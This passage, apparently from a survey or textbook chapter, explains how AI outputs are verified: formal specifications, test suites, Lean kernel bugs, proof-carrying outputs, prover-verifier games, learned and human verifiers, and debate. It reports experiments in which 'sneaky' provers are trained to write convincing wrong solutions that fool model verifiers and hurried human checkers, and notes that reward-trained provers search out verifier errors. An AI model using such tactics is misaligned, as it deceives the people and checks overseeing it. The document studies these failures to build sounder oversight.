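Misu and colleagues find such gaps by testing the specification against examples. They take an input with its correct output and use the verifier to check whether the specification permits that pair, then alter the output and check again. If the sorting program's input is 3, 1, 2, a good specification permits the output 1, 2, 3 and rules out 1, 2, 4 and the empty list. The first version above permits all three outputs. Only 35.6% of the accepted specifications both permitted most of the correct outputs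 and ruled out most of the altered ones. Several of the models date from 2024, and the figure includes some poor prompts, so it isn't a good estimate for current models. It does show that a verifier's acceptance is weak evidence that the specification is right.

The same test can guide a model while it writes a specification. All three coding agents that received the test results produced good specifications for more tasks, and Misu and colleagues confirmed this on examples the agents hadn't seen. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) used a similar approach with Claude Opus 4.5 on 110 Dafny programs. In several attempts, the tests exposed a missing or weak condition after Dafny had verified the program. For four programs, the input conditions were too weak or the result conditions were too strong. The model corrected all four after Dafny accepted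 test cases that it should have rejected.

Both approaches need someone to supply correct outputs, and they cover only the examples tried. They make a bad specification less likely but can't rule it out.

### Test suites

Most software has no formal specification, so developers judge a program by running it on a set of tests. The tests act as a verifier that is neither sound nor complete.

It isn't sound because it covers finitely many inputs. A program that stores the expected outputs of a fixed suite and returns them passes every time, which makes the soundness error 1. Ordinary mistakes get through as well. Misu and colleagues planted small faults in Java methods and checked how many their test suites would catch. On one benchmark, five carefully chosen tests for each method ran 98.7% of its branches but caught only 89.1% of the faults. The example tests that came with the benchmark caught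 81.3%. (A few planted faults don't change what a method does, so no test could catch them.)

A test suite isn't complete if it rejects correct programs. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard measure of coding ability, gives a model real bug reports from open-source projects and runs tests on its repairs. In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed to solve them. At least 82 of these (59.4%) had flawed tests that reject correct solutions, for instance by requiring an error message that the bug report never mentioned. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, and concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well.

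The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because bad tests are most likely to be found in problems that models keep failing. But even if the other 362 problems were flawless, about 16% of the benchmark would have this fault.

Formal verifiers also reject correct programs. Dafny does this when a loop invariant is missing, but the prover can often add the invariant and try again. When a wrong test rejects a correct repair, the model can get a repair accepted only by guessing what the test expects.

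### The code that does the checking

Even with a correct specification, the user still depends on the verifier's code. In Lean that is mainly the kernel, because it rejects any invalid proof that the rest of the software produces. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) also calls the kernel the *trusted computing base*.

The kernel checks that a conclusion follows from the axioms, so a user should also check which axioms a proof relies on. Lean has three standard ones. Roughly, two statements that imply each other are equal, one can pick an element from any non-empty collection, and items that a definition groups together count as equal. A file may add others, and if it adds the conjecture it is supposed to prove, the kernel will accept the "proof". Such an addition is easy to spot because Lean can list every axiom behind a theorem, including the placeholder `sorry`. *A Kernel-Certified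 Verification of the Erdős-Mollin-Walsh Conjecture below 10^14* (2026) runs this check on 260 theorems each time its code changes. It also recomputes the numbers in its 3,524 certificates with a separate Python program.

Long calculations are hard to check this way because the kernel is slow. A Lean command called `native_decide` runs a calculation as compiled code and accepts the result without a kernel check. The user then also has to trust the Lean compiler and other software, so Mathlib doesn't accept such proofs. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026) relied on the command for a computation of about 478,000 processor-hours, or about 55 years on one processor. The paper also gives a toy example in which Lean accepts a false statement through `native_decide`. It reports repeating about half of the selected batches with a slower method and describes a second proof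 in which the kernel evaluates every check.

#### Bugs in the kernel

A kernel bug can be serious because a proof of one false statement can be turned into a proof of any statement whatever. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), a large collaboration that used Lean, calls such bugs rare but not non-existent. The summer of 2026 produced several:

- On 22 July, Lean (2026) fixed a kernel bug that a researcher had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Users who followed the recommended procedure for untrusted proofs were safe.
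- Six days later, Lean fixed a second kernel bug, which could defeat that procedure as well.
- In September, the security firm Trail of Bits described a flaw outside the kernel in *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). It had made Lean display a nonsensical proof as correct. The firm found it while using GPT-5.6 to review code.

Other proof assistants have similar records. Coq, now called Rocq, publishes a list of critical bugs that goes back to version 8.0. In one of the bugs still open, the command that lists a proof's assumptions can miss an unsafe step. VulnCheck's *coq and rocq prover print assumptions omits unsafe universe checking* notes that Rocq's standalone proof checker catches it.

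The main protection is a second program that re-checks the proof. Lean Kernel Arena runs more than a dozen such programs, in languages from Rust to Haskell, on the same test cases. One of them, *Lean4Lean* (2026), can check all of Mathlib and takes only 20% to 50% longer than the official kernel. But it derives from the official code, and Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that *Lean4Lean* probably shares some of that code's bugs, so a checker written from scratch gives better protection.

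The Lean bug of 28 July tested the value of independent checking. The independent checker nanoda didn't have the same bug, but older versions had an unrelated one, and a false proof could be written that got past both Lean and those versions. According to the *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576*, nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a week before Lean's was reported. The postmortem concludes that independent checking still works, as long as users keep both programs up to date.

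These cases matter more for self-proving models than they did for human mathematicians, who rarely looked for ways to fool Lean. A model trained on the verifier's verdict is rewarded for any proof that V accepts, valid or not, and current models can evidently help find such bugs. Still, a bug in the code is the easier of the two problems to repair. Once the developers fix the kernel, anyone can rerun the old proofs to see which fail, whereas even a well-written kernel will accept the proof about the empty-list program.

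Some proofs also don't cover the final product that people use. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes a project in which no human reviews any proof, so the only remaining questions are whether the proof checked and whether the statement is the intended one. In the project's hardware work, Lean's kernel checks the step from the specification to the generated design files, but it can't check that the chip-design software reads those files correctly or turns them into the right circuit. Separate tools do that, and the user has to trust them too.

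### Proof-carrying outputs

Companies that act on a model's answers may later have to show what they relied on. *Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system for this called *proof-carrying output*. The name comes from proof-carrying code, which George Necula published in 1997. In that scheme, the supplier of a program also sends a proof that the program meets the customer's safety policy.

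1. A named authority publishes a rule φ that a program can evaluate. An output y complies with the rule for a signed input x exactly if φ(x, y) = 1.
2. The AI system returns y with a proof that it complies.
3. Independent programs check the proof.
4. Before acting on y, the user records a cryptographic commitment on a *ledger*, a list to which entries can only be added. It covers the query, the specification, the output, the proof, the version of the checking program and the time.
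5. The user reveals the proof only if an auditor asks for it.

The commitment hides its contents until the audit and prevents the user from changing them. An answer and its proof don't by themselves show who relied on them or when. Avni and colleagues therefore consider the ledger their main contribution to security.

They built working versions for three cases. In tax computation, φ expresses the published rules, and the proof shows that the amount follows from the signed documents. The proof probably saves little work here, since an authority could recalculate the tax, and the record is more useful. For autonomous vehicles, the rules concern quantities that change over time. A rule might require the vehicle to slow to 30 km/h within two seconds whenever the gap to the car ahead falls below 20 metres. The third case is recommendation transparency, where a rule could limit a platform to ranking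 factors it has disclosed.

In a related proposal, *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026), the customer fixes a policy and the agent sends a certificate with each action. The certificates don't have to reveal private data.

Recording a bad check in a ledger doesn't make the check any better. *Bounded Loops* (2026), which describes a similar record for AI agents, points out that an entry shows only that a check passed, not that it should have. Someone who can rewrite the entire record can also recompute the links between its entries, so detecting this requires an outside party to hold a copy of the latest entry.

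Avni and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover free-form prose, the authenticity of the inputs, or the correctness of the specification. The last exclusion matters even for taxes, because somebody has to turn the official instructions into φ. In *Law And Order* (2026), a language model does this by writing a small function for each cell of a tax form. A program compares the results with sample returns and has the model rewrite any function whose result doesn't match. Tax forms suit this method because the samples include the intermediate values, which show where a mistake lies. But φ could still contain an unnoticed error in a deduction that none of the sample returns claims.

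### Has the hard part only moved?

A sceptic can object that proofs replace one difficult task, judging the answer, with another, judging the specification. The user probably knows less about formal logic than about taxes or sorting. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, favours formal methods for overseeing AI but accepts this point. Even when the verifier can check the answer, a person has to check that the specification asks the right question, and we may not be able to delegate deciding what we want.

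The talk *Provably Safe AI* presents the same division of labour as an advantage. A person writes the specification, an AI system writes the program and the proof, and the person needs only a small proof checker. The specification for sorting takes two lines, however clever or long the sorting program is. People have to review it only once and can then use it for any number of answers.

The benefit depends on how many answers one review covers. If experts spend 40 hours reviewing the tax rule φ and it applies to 100,000 returns, the review takes about a second and a half per return. A review of the verifier for greatest common divisors covers even more, since its two conditions apply to every pair of numbers. By contrast, each of OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts contains different claims and needs its own review, though comparing a formal statement with the text is usually still far less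 work than reading the proof.

When a specification is shared, an error in φ could make thousands of returns wrong in the same way, even though each has a valid proof. But more people would be looking at φ and might notice the error, and one correction would fix all later returns. The ledger would help with earlier returns, since an audit can establish which version of the rule each one used.

The reply is convincing for the setting that Amit and colleagues had in mind, where a person designs one verifier for one F* and many users rely on it. It is much weaker for a general assistant that receives a new kind of request every minute. Nobody will spend 40 hours on each, and if the assistant writes the specification itself, the results of Wang and colleagues suggest that a proof may certify the wrong thing. Writing the specification before anyone sees the answer, and testing it on altered outputs,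 would help. But nobody knows how to write φ for a request such as "summarise this report fairly".

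## When the verifier is itself a model or a person

For most questions people ask a language model, nobody knows how to write a verifier. No program can reliably decide whether a solution written in English is valid, or whether code does what a paragraph of instructions describes. Instead, a second model can learn to accept or reject the first model's answers, or a person can do so, but nobody has proved that either kind of verifier is sound.

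### A game between two networks

Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, asked whether two neural networks could develop a proof system by training against each other. In their *prover-verifier game*, the prover sends one message about a yes/no question, and the verifier then outputs q, the probability it assigns to "yes". Training makes each network's loss as small as possible:

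- The verifier's loss is −log q if the correct answer is "yes" and −log(1 − q) if it is "no".
- The prover's loss is −log q, whatever the correct answer is.

The networks therefore cooperate when the answer is "yes" and compete when it is "no". To do well on both kinds of question, the verifier has to accept good proofs of true claims (completeness) and reject every message in support of a false one (soundness).

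An *equilibrium* is a pair of strategies that neither player can improve by changing its own. Anil and colleagues worked out when an equilibrium is a complete and sound proof system, assuming that at least one such system exists. The answer depends on the order in which the players fix their strategies and the question is revealed. They compared eight versions of the game:

- If the verifier commits first and the question comes later (two versions), the equilibria are exactly the complete and sound systems. The prover would exploit any gap in the verifier's strategy, so the verifier does better with a strategy that has none.
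- If both commit at the same time, before the question, every complete and sound system is an equilibrium, but so are some useless ones. For example, the verifier may ignore all messages while the prover sends nonsense, and neither gains by changing alone.
- If the prover commits first, then the verifier, and the question comes last, the prover does best by sending messages that carry no information. Any message that gave away a "no" would let the verifier push q towards 0, and the prover's loss would grow without limit.
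- If the verifier sees the question before it chooses a strategy (four versions), it can simply choose the strategy "always output the correct answer to this question", so the equilibrium involves no proof.

In the versions that work, as in the classical definition, the verifier is fixed first and the provers can then adapt to it. But simulating that order in training takes a lot of computation, so Anil and colleagues updated the prover and verifier networks in turn and then tested the result.

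In one experiment, each image was a 10 × 10 grid of red and blue squares containing one plus sign, and the verifier had to decide whether a claim about the plus sign's colour was true. The verifier could process only part of the image, so it needed the prover to send it a location to check. After training, the prover sent the location of the plus sign when the claim was true. When the claim was false, the prover sent the location of the most convincing patch it could find, and the verifier checked that patch and rejected the claim.

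Anil and colleagues then froze the verifier and continued to train the prover against it. The verifier rejected all false claims. When they instead optimised the messages directly, without a prover network, it rejected 99%. Another verifier, trained with a prover that was always helpful, rejected none. It had never seen a misleading message, so its accuracy during training did not reveal this weakness. (The paper's table labels these rejection rates "precision", while its caption calls them "specificity". Specificity, the share of false claims rejected, is the correct label, because precision cannot be zero for a verifier that accepts every true claim.) Anil and colleagues acknowledge that even the first verifier might accept some wrong proofs that are hard to find.

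### Legible solutions to school mathematics

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, played a version of this game at OpenAI with language models from the GPT-4 family. The questions were grade-school word problems. A single model played two provers, depending on its prompt. Training rewarded the *helpful* prover for correct solutions that the verifier scored highly, and the *sneaky* prover for wrong solutions that it scored highly. In the main experiments, the verifier had used only a thousandth of the prover's computation in its initial training. Each round had two steps:

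1. A fresh copy of the verifier learns to score correct solutions above wrong ones. Its examples come from the original model and from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. A fresh copy of the prover learns by reinforcement learning to get high scores in both roles.

Both steps need stored answers, because a solution counts as correct if its final answer matches the stored one. A solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning therefore counts as correct.

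Kirchner and colleagues also tested whether solutions that a small verifier can check are easier for people to check, giving contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. For comparison, they trained another model only to give correct answers. Its accuracy rose the most, but its solutions grew longer and later became largely unintelligible. The contractors judged them more slowly and made more mistakes. Over the rounds of the prover-verifier game, the contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, they judged them about as well as the original model's solutions, although the trained prover solved many more problems.

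It still solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correct answers. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* reports accuracies of 60% and 80%, respectively. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a *legibility tax*.

The sneaky prover also improved. Its early solutions often contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones might contain a single error in translating words into an equation. The contractors caught fewer of these wrong solutions in later rounds, though Kirchner and colleagues warn that this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. If the result holds up, training a model to fool a small verifier also teaches it to fool people who have little time to check.

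The relative size of the two models also mattered. Training became unstable when the verifier was ten times smaller than in the main experiments. When it was as large as the prover, it stopped becoming more robust from round to round, possibly because a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a similar model. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that badly chosen training settings caused either problem.

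#### Separating the solver from the translator

In February 2026, *Mitigating Legibility Tax* proposed to avoid the tax by dividing the work between two models. A *solver* trains only for correct answers and then stays fixed. A *translator* learns to rewrite the solver's solutions in a form the verifier can check, without changing the final answer. The translator also has a sneaky role, in which it receives the correct answer and has to argue convincingly for a different one. With Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) as the starting point for the solver and translator, and a verifier of 1.5 billion parameters, the accuracy on 1,024 test problems was:

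| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Prover from the ordinary game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer in 99.8% of cases, so accuracy could hardly have changed. It is less clear that the translations are easier to check. In the second round, the sneaky translator needed more training to find convincing wrong proofs, which suggests a stronger verifier, and the honest translations generally became shorter and better structured. But the experiment involved no people, so it doesn't repeat the test that made the 2024 result interesting. The paper mentions that the ordinary game may also have done badly because its prover had no room to reason before writing the proof.

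The translator also has to handle the solver's wrong answers, which make up 43% of the total. In the game that the paper analyses, the translator defends these answers too, and the paper proves that the equilibria are still complete and sound. In the actual training, a convincing proof of a wrong answer lowers the translator's reward. This penalty is sensible, but the theorem doesn't cover a game that includes it.

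### Longer conversations and the worst case

In all of these games, the prover sends one message and the verifier asks no questions. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) studies what changes when the verifier can ask questions. It also shows that the result of Anil and colleagues depends on restrictions on the strategies the networks may use. Without these restrictions, an equilibrium may not be a valid proof system, and vice versa.

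A loss averaged over questions can be misleading. Suppose one verifier gives the wrong verdict a quarter of the time on every question, whatever the prover does. Repetition can make its error arbitrarily small, so it provides a valid interactive proof. A second verifier is always right on 99% of questions and always wrong on the rest. Its average error is 1%, so training to minimize average error favors it, but repetition doesn't reduce its error on the questions it gets wrong.

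Hammond and Adam-Day therefore define the losses by the worst question of each kind:

- verifier: (largest error on any "yes" question) + (largest error on any "no" question)
- prover: (largest error on any "yes" question) − (largest error on any "no" question)

They prove that, when a valid proof system exists, the valid systems are exactly the approximate equilibria of this game when the verifier commits to its strategy first. A proof system can therefore be sought by training, but this is hard because a network can train only on the questions it is given. They suggest adding a third network that searches for the worst questions, though their experiments use simpler training methods.

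They also place the existing protocols in one framework and compare the questions that each could settle in theory:

| Protocol | Provers | Messages | Questions covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of Anil and colleagues | one | one | NP |
| Merlin–Arthur classifiers | two | one round | like NP, but the verifier may use randomness |
| Debate | two, arguing for opposite answers | several rounds | polynomial space |
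| Neural interactive proof | one | several rounds | polynomial space |
| The same with two provers | two that can't communicate | several rounds | those with certificates checkable in exponential time |

In the first experiment, small networks had to decide whether two graphs with about ten vertices were isomorphic. With one prover and several rounds, the verifier became almost perfect at recognising true cases, while the other protocols didn't improve it. Hammond and Adam-Day attribute this mainly to the task, because the verifier can pick a vertex in one graph and ask for a matching vertex in the other. It can't use this strategy if it can't ask anything, and the strategy is harder to learn with two provers.

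The second experiment is closer to practical use. The verifier had to judge whether Python programs solved programming puzzles stated in English. GPT-4o mini had put subtle bugs into half of the programs, typically by changing about seven characters. GPT-4o was the prover and GPT-4o mini the verifier, and both received eight rounds of further training. Every protocol was somewhat more accurate than a verifier trained to judge the code without a prover. The neural interactive proofs, with one or two provers, improved accuracy the most, by about 11%.

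However, part of that gain reflects a weak comparison. Hammond and Adam-Day changed the training method to stop the lone verifier from rejecting too many programs. This greatly improved the lone verifier's accuracy but had little effect on the protocols' average accuracy.

Hammond and Adam-Day also ran every test case ten times and counted those the verifier got wrong every time. Most protocols had clearly fewer of these cases than the verifier alone, and the protocol with two provers had the fewest. This count is a closer measure of soundness than average accuracy, but it covers only the sampled programs and the provers in the experiment. They warn that their methods shouldn't be understood as guaranteeing safety.

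### Searching for the verifier's errors

A learned verifier could do well in all of these tests and still accept some wrong answers every time. The argument that good test results don't amount to soundness has three premises:

1. Soundness is a claim about every prover and every wrong answer.
2. The designers of a learned verifier have no proof of that claim. They know only how often it made mistakes with the provers they tried.
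3. Training a prover on the verifier's verdicts makes whatever it accepts more likely, including wrong answers, so the training searches for the verifier's errors.

The first two premises imply that the measured error rate isn't a soundness error. The third implies that the error rate is probably higher than measured for a prover that trained against this verifier. The same search does no harm in RLVF with the verifier for greatest common divisors, because no wrong answer has a valid proof.

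A user who keeps asking the model until the verifier accepts an answer is also searching for the verifier's errors, even if nobody trained the model against that verifier.

Kirchner and colleagues provide direct evidence for the third premise. In one series of experiments, they rewarded provers only for raising the verifier's score, not for being right. They trained provers against the first verifiers until fewer than 20% of the provers' answers were correct.

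#### Adversarial training

These experiments also support the most obvious defense, which is to add the successful attacks to the verifier's training examples and repeat the process. After several rounds, a prover generally took longer to find wrong solutions that scored well, and against some verifiers it no longer found any.

Kirchner and colleagues also trained new sneaky provers, using three different reward rules, to attack the verifiers from the main game. Verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's computation withstood all the attacks from the second round onwards, for the full 8,000 training steps of each attack. Two of the three kinds of attack kept succeeding until the fifth round against verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's computation.

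These tests show only that particular attacks failed after a given amount of computation. That helps someone estimate how much computation an attack would take, but a longer or different attack may succeed. Kirchner and colleagues call their own tests far from complete.

#### Limiting the provers

Another reply is to question the first premise. A user who gets all answers from one company's model may not care whether some other prover could fool the verifier. Kirchner and colleagues accordingly define soundness to require only that no prover from the same family of models can get a wrong answer accepted.

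Cryptographers make a similar concession when they use arguments, which are sound only against provers with limited computing power. But the security of an argument depends on the difficulty of a stated problem that many people have tried and failed to solve. Nobody has a comparable reason to believe that no setting of a large model's parameters would fool a given verifier. Trying a few settings doesn't show this, and in their second test, Anil and colleagues optimised messages directly, without needing a prover network. A proof of soundness for one family of models would hold for every question, but it would no longer apply once the company changed to a different kind of model.

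### How many examples a sound verifier needs

The second premise need not hold. In *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025) study when a verifier learned from examples comes with a guarantee. Their verifier reads a problem and a solution one step at a time, decides whether each new step is legitimate, and accepts the solution if it approves every step. The learner picks a verifier from a set H of candidates, which Balcan and colleagues assume includes a perfect one.

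The easier goal is to judge *typical* solutions correctly. The learner receives m random solutions, some right and some wrong, with the first wrong step marked in each faulty one. It picks any candidate that agrees with all of these labels. With probability at least 1 − δ, this candidate errs on at most a share ε of new solutions from the same source, provided that

m ≥ (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε,

where |H| is the number of candidates. The proof takes two lines. A candidate that errs on more than a share ε of solutions agrees with all m labels with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). The chance that any such candidate survives is therefore at most |H| × e^(−εm), and the bound on m makes this no larger than δ. For a million candidates and ε = δ = 1%, about 1,840 examples are enough.

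The guarantee covers only new solutions from the same source. Balcan and colleagues point out that a model can easily produce solutions from outside that source. If the verifier rejects the fourth step, the model keeps replacing it until something passes. The solution that passes may be of a kind the learner never saw.

The harder goal is to reject *every* wrong solution, whoever wrote it, for all but a share ε of problems. The amount of data this requires depends on what the learner receives. If each problem has only a few correct solutions and the learner gets all of them, the formula for m stays the same, but m now counts problems. Because the list is complete, the learner can infer that any step that departs from it is wrong, so one problem supplies examples of every possible wrong step. If a valid solution is missing from the list, the learner will treat it as wrong too.

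Most problems have far too many correct solutions to list, so suppose the learner gets only one random correct solution per problem. Without wrong solutions, it can't rule out a candidate for being too lenient. To be safe, it can accept only solutions that all the remaining candidates accept. If each of a million candidates rejects a different style of solution, the learner can't accept a style until it has been given a correct solution in that style, because the candidate that rejects it might be the perfect one.

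Balcan and colleagues prove that the number of examples now grows roughly in proportion to |H| itself instead of its logarithm. With a million candidates, their bound for accepting at least 90% of correct solutions on 99% of problems comes to about 690 million examples. (Families of verifiers with a particular structure escape this growth.)

The resulting verifier never accepts a wrong solution to any problem, so its soundness error is 0. But the method is impractical for language models. Even a network with only 1,000 yes/no settings gives 2^1,000 candidates, and nobody knows whether any network of a given size judges English arguments perfectly.

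A verifier that meets the harder goal can also be strong enough to replace the prover. Suppose each problem has one listed solution, and the verifier rejects the first step that departs from it. Someone who knows no mathematics could then find the solution by trying possible steps at each point until one passes. If there are 50 possible steps at each point and the solution has 100 steps, this takes at most 5,000 checks. The method is infeasible when each step is a sentence, because there are far too many possible sentences to try.

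### Reporting only what the verifier accepts

A system can also give up soundness and use the verifier to decide when to abstain. In May 2026, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster tested this in *Trust but Verify*, using existing language models without further training.

The prover picks an answer to a multiple-choice question and supports it with three to five separate claims. The verifier can accept, reject, or challenge the claim that looks weakest, and the prover then defends that claim or changes its answer. In the standard setting, the attempt fails if the verifier hasn't accepted after 12 turns. The system reports an answer as reliable only if the verifier accepts it and the prover has not changed its answer at any point.

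On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the prover and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 the verifier. The system marked 77% of its answers as reliable, and 84.2% of those were correct, so a user who asked 100 questions would receive about 12 wrong answers marked as reliable. Accuracy on the remaining questions was about 30 percentage points lower, so roughly half of those answers were right. A stricter pair, GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.4-mini, marked only 43% of answers as reliable, but 97.6% of those were correct.

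The results were worse on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many academic fields. With some weaker pairs of models, accepted answers were no more accurate than rejected ones, and sometimes less. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that the verifier didn't know enough about the subjects to judge the arguments. A user can't detect this from the verdicts alone and would need questions with known answers.

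Sedoc and colleagues do not claim that their method is sound. As in other kinds of selective prediction, labelled questions can bound its error rate only for the same pair of models and new questions from the same source. If someone then trains the prover to get its answers accepted, the bound no longer applies.

Zhang and colleagues report two tests in which they instructed the prover to defend a wrong answer. The verifier rejected most of these attempts. But they hadn't trained the prover against the verifier, so it was a weaker adversary than the sneaky provers of 2024.

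### People as verifiers

A person who checks a model's claim makes mistakes of two kinds, accepting false claims and rejecting true ones. In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues bounded both for their piece-by-piece protocol, in which the person rejects a claim as soon as one check fails. They require two figures for each check: how likely a false claim is to pass if the person carries out the check correctly, and how likely the person is to carry it out wrongly. The first has to hold for every strategy the model might use. Given these figures, the probability of ever accepting a false claim stays below a chosen limit, even if the person picks each question in response to earlier answers. A true claim gets through with a probability of at least

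(chance that the model answers adequately and the person checks correctly in round 1) × (the same for round 2) × …

Freivalds' test for matrix products illustrates the tradeoff between accepting wrong answers and rejecting correct ones. A wrong product passes one trial with probability at most 50%. Suppose a person does the arithmetic by hand and has at most a 5% chance of making a mistake in each trial, regardless of what happened in earlier trials. A wrong product then passes a trial with probability at most 55%, and a correct one passes with probability at least 95%.

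| Trials that must all pass | Wrong product accepted | Correct product accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | at most 55% | at least 95% |
| 5 | at most 5% | at least 77% |
| 10 | at most 0.3% | at least 60% |

For a program, extra trials only take more time, but for a person each one is another chance to reject a correct answer by mistake. In this example, no number of trials both keeps false acceptances below 1% and accepts 90% of correct products. A more careful person, who makes a mistake in only 1% of trials, could achieve both with seven.

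Careful checking tires people, so Zhang and colleagues model a check as less reliable when it is harder or gets less attention. In their example, five random trials of a matrix product meet the chosen limits for both kinds of mistake, while multiplying the matrices directly with the same total effort doesn't. They assumed a number for the difficulty of each task, and no people took part.

Small checks don't always help. Suppose a conference schedule has to meet 200 requirements and violates exactly one. Checking one requirement at random finds the violation with probability 1/200. To find it with 95% probability, the organiser would need about 600 random checks, three times as many as checking the whole list. Freivalds' test is much more efficient because every trial depends on all entries of the matrices, so each trial has a good chance of detecting a single wrong entry.

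No known test has this property for arguments in plain English. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some of the invalid arguments, but their opinions on single steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

A person's error rate may also depend on the prover. The contractors in the 2024 experiment apparently missed more mistakes as the sneaky prover improved, so an error rate measured on ordinary solutions may understate the rate on solutions written to deceive. The same holds for a model verifier, so Zhang and colleagues allow one in their protocol only if someone can bound its chance of accepting a false claim, whatever prover it faces.

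## Answers that depend on human judgement or outside data

Suppose a model drafts a contract with 10,000 clauses, and the contract is acceptable only if a lawyer would approve every one. Nobody can write a formal specification of what a lawyer would approve, so Lean and Dafny can't check the contract. The lawyer could read all 10,000 clauses, but then a proof would save no work. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) uses a long contract as its main example and points out that even single characters matter. One misplaced comma cost the US government $38.4 million.

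The review procedure can be as simple as putting each clause to the lawyer and accepting the contract if the lawyer rejects none. The lawyer's judgement is the only part that a computation can query but not inspect. Complexity theorists call such a source of answers an *oracle*. A database, a web search or a camera can play the same role. The oracle's answers are correct by definition, so the model ignores the mistakes that people make when they check things. The aim is a verifier that queries the oracle far fewer times than the full procedure would.

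### Why the known proofs fail

In the sum-check example, the verifier could turn the formula into a polynomial and evaluate it at a = 5, b = 3 and c = 2 because it had the formula. Suppose the bracket (a or b) were instead a lawyer's verdict on a clause with two optional passages, where a and b show whether each passage is included. The lawyer could judge the four possible versions of the clause, but not a = 5 and b = 3, which doesn't correspond to any version. Some polynomial matches the lawyer's verdicts on all four versions, but the verifier would need all four verdicts to write it down. With 40 optional passages, it would need about a trillion verdicts.

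Doubly-efficient proofs have the same problem, because they need an equation for every gate of the computation, and nobody has such equations for the lawyer's judgement.

A theorem about proofs *relativizes* if it stays true when the prover, the verifier and the computation all get access to the same oracle, whichever oracle that is. IP = PSPACE doesn't relativize because it is false with some oracles, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out. *How to Avoid Debate* reports that the alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute claims a result about interactive proofs must relativize to be relevant to AI safety.

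Cryptographers came to the question because they often want a proof about a program that itself verifies proofs. Chen, Chiesa and Spooner, in *On Succinct Non-Interactive Arguments in Relativized Worlds*, explain that this is difficult because some of the most attractive proof systems are known only in a model with a *random oracle*, an idealised hash function that returns a random output for each new input and the same output if the input is repeated. A proof about such a verifier is therefore a proof about a computation that queries the oracle. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2025), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist*, proved that no succinct argument in this model can handle all such computations.

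Suppose a procedure asks the random oracle 10,000 yes/no questions and reports whether the number of "yes" answers is even. Changing any one answer changes the result, and no answer gives any information about the others. A dishonest prover can report 9,999 true answers and a single false one. A verifier that repeats 100 of the questions has a 1% chance of finding the false answer, and it must repeat nearly all of them to find it reliably. The theorem covers arguments, so assuming that the prover has limited computing power doesn't help.

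That leaves two ways out. One can add a second prover, or one can give up on some computations.

### Two provers who disagree

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the second prover in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). In a *debate*, one model, the advocate, claims that the contract is acceptable, and another, the critic, disputes this. If clause 7,000 is void, the critic names it and the lawyer reads only that clause.

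The method also works when each step of a review depends on the steps before it. Suppose the review has 1,024 steps. The advocate states what the reviewer's notes would contain after step 512, and the critic picks the half in which it sees a mistake. After ten rounds only one step is left, and the verifier checks it with at most one question to the lawyer. Irving and colleagues showed that debates can settle every problem solvable in polynomial space. A single prover can do that too, but the theorem about debates relativizes, which means it still holds when every party can consult the same outside source, such as the lawyer.

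Soundness is now weaker, requiring only that an honest advocate or critic win against every possible opponent. If the advocate and critic are both dishonest, or the critic fails to notice clause 7,000, the verifier may accept a bad contract.

The 2018 theorem also assumes the honest debater has unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues removed this assumption with *doubly-efficient debate*. The advocate writes out all T steps of the review, the critic names a wrong step, and the verifier checks only that step. The honest debater does roughly T × log T work, little more than carrying out the review, and wins even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. The lawyer answers a constant number of questions, however long the contract is. The protocol uses *cross-examination*, in which the parties can question copies of a debater that don't communicate with each other. With a language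 model, this only requires removing the earlier messages from its context.

During training, the debaters predict what the lawyer would say, and a real person answers only the verifier's questions. Once the system is in use, no person takes part. The user trusts the advocate's answer unless the critic objects, so the assurance for this contract depends on the critic's ability to spot a bad clause.

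#### Lawyers who disagree

Two lawyers may judge the same clause differently. In a second version of the protocol, the advocate therefore states, for each judgement, how likely a person is to give a particular answer. If the critic disputes that probability, the verifier asks many people the question and compares the share who give that answer with the advocate's figure. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of studies on caffeine and learning. If the advocate claims that a person would find one of the studies flawed with probability 3/4, the advocate wins the dispute when about three quarters of the raters find that study flawed.

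The number of raters doesn't depend on T, but it is enormous. It grows with the square of a number K, which limits how strongly the final verdict reacts to small changes in the judges' probabilities. Even for K = 1, the published protocol takes about 20 million judgements of the disputed question, because it has to detect differences of 1/600. A standard sample-size calculation for that precision still gives about 600,000. (Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved the theorem in Lean, with different constants.)

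For the contract, K is about 10,000, because if every clause becomes slightly less likely to pass, the chance that all 10,000 pass can drop by up to 10,000 times as much. The protocol saves judgements only when K is well below the square root of T, so it doesn't help here unless the lawyers agree on every clause.

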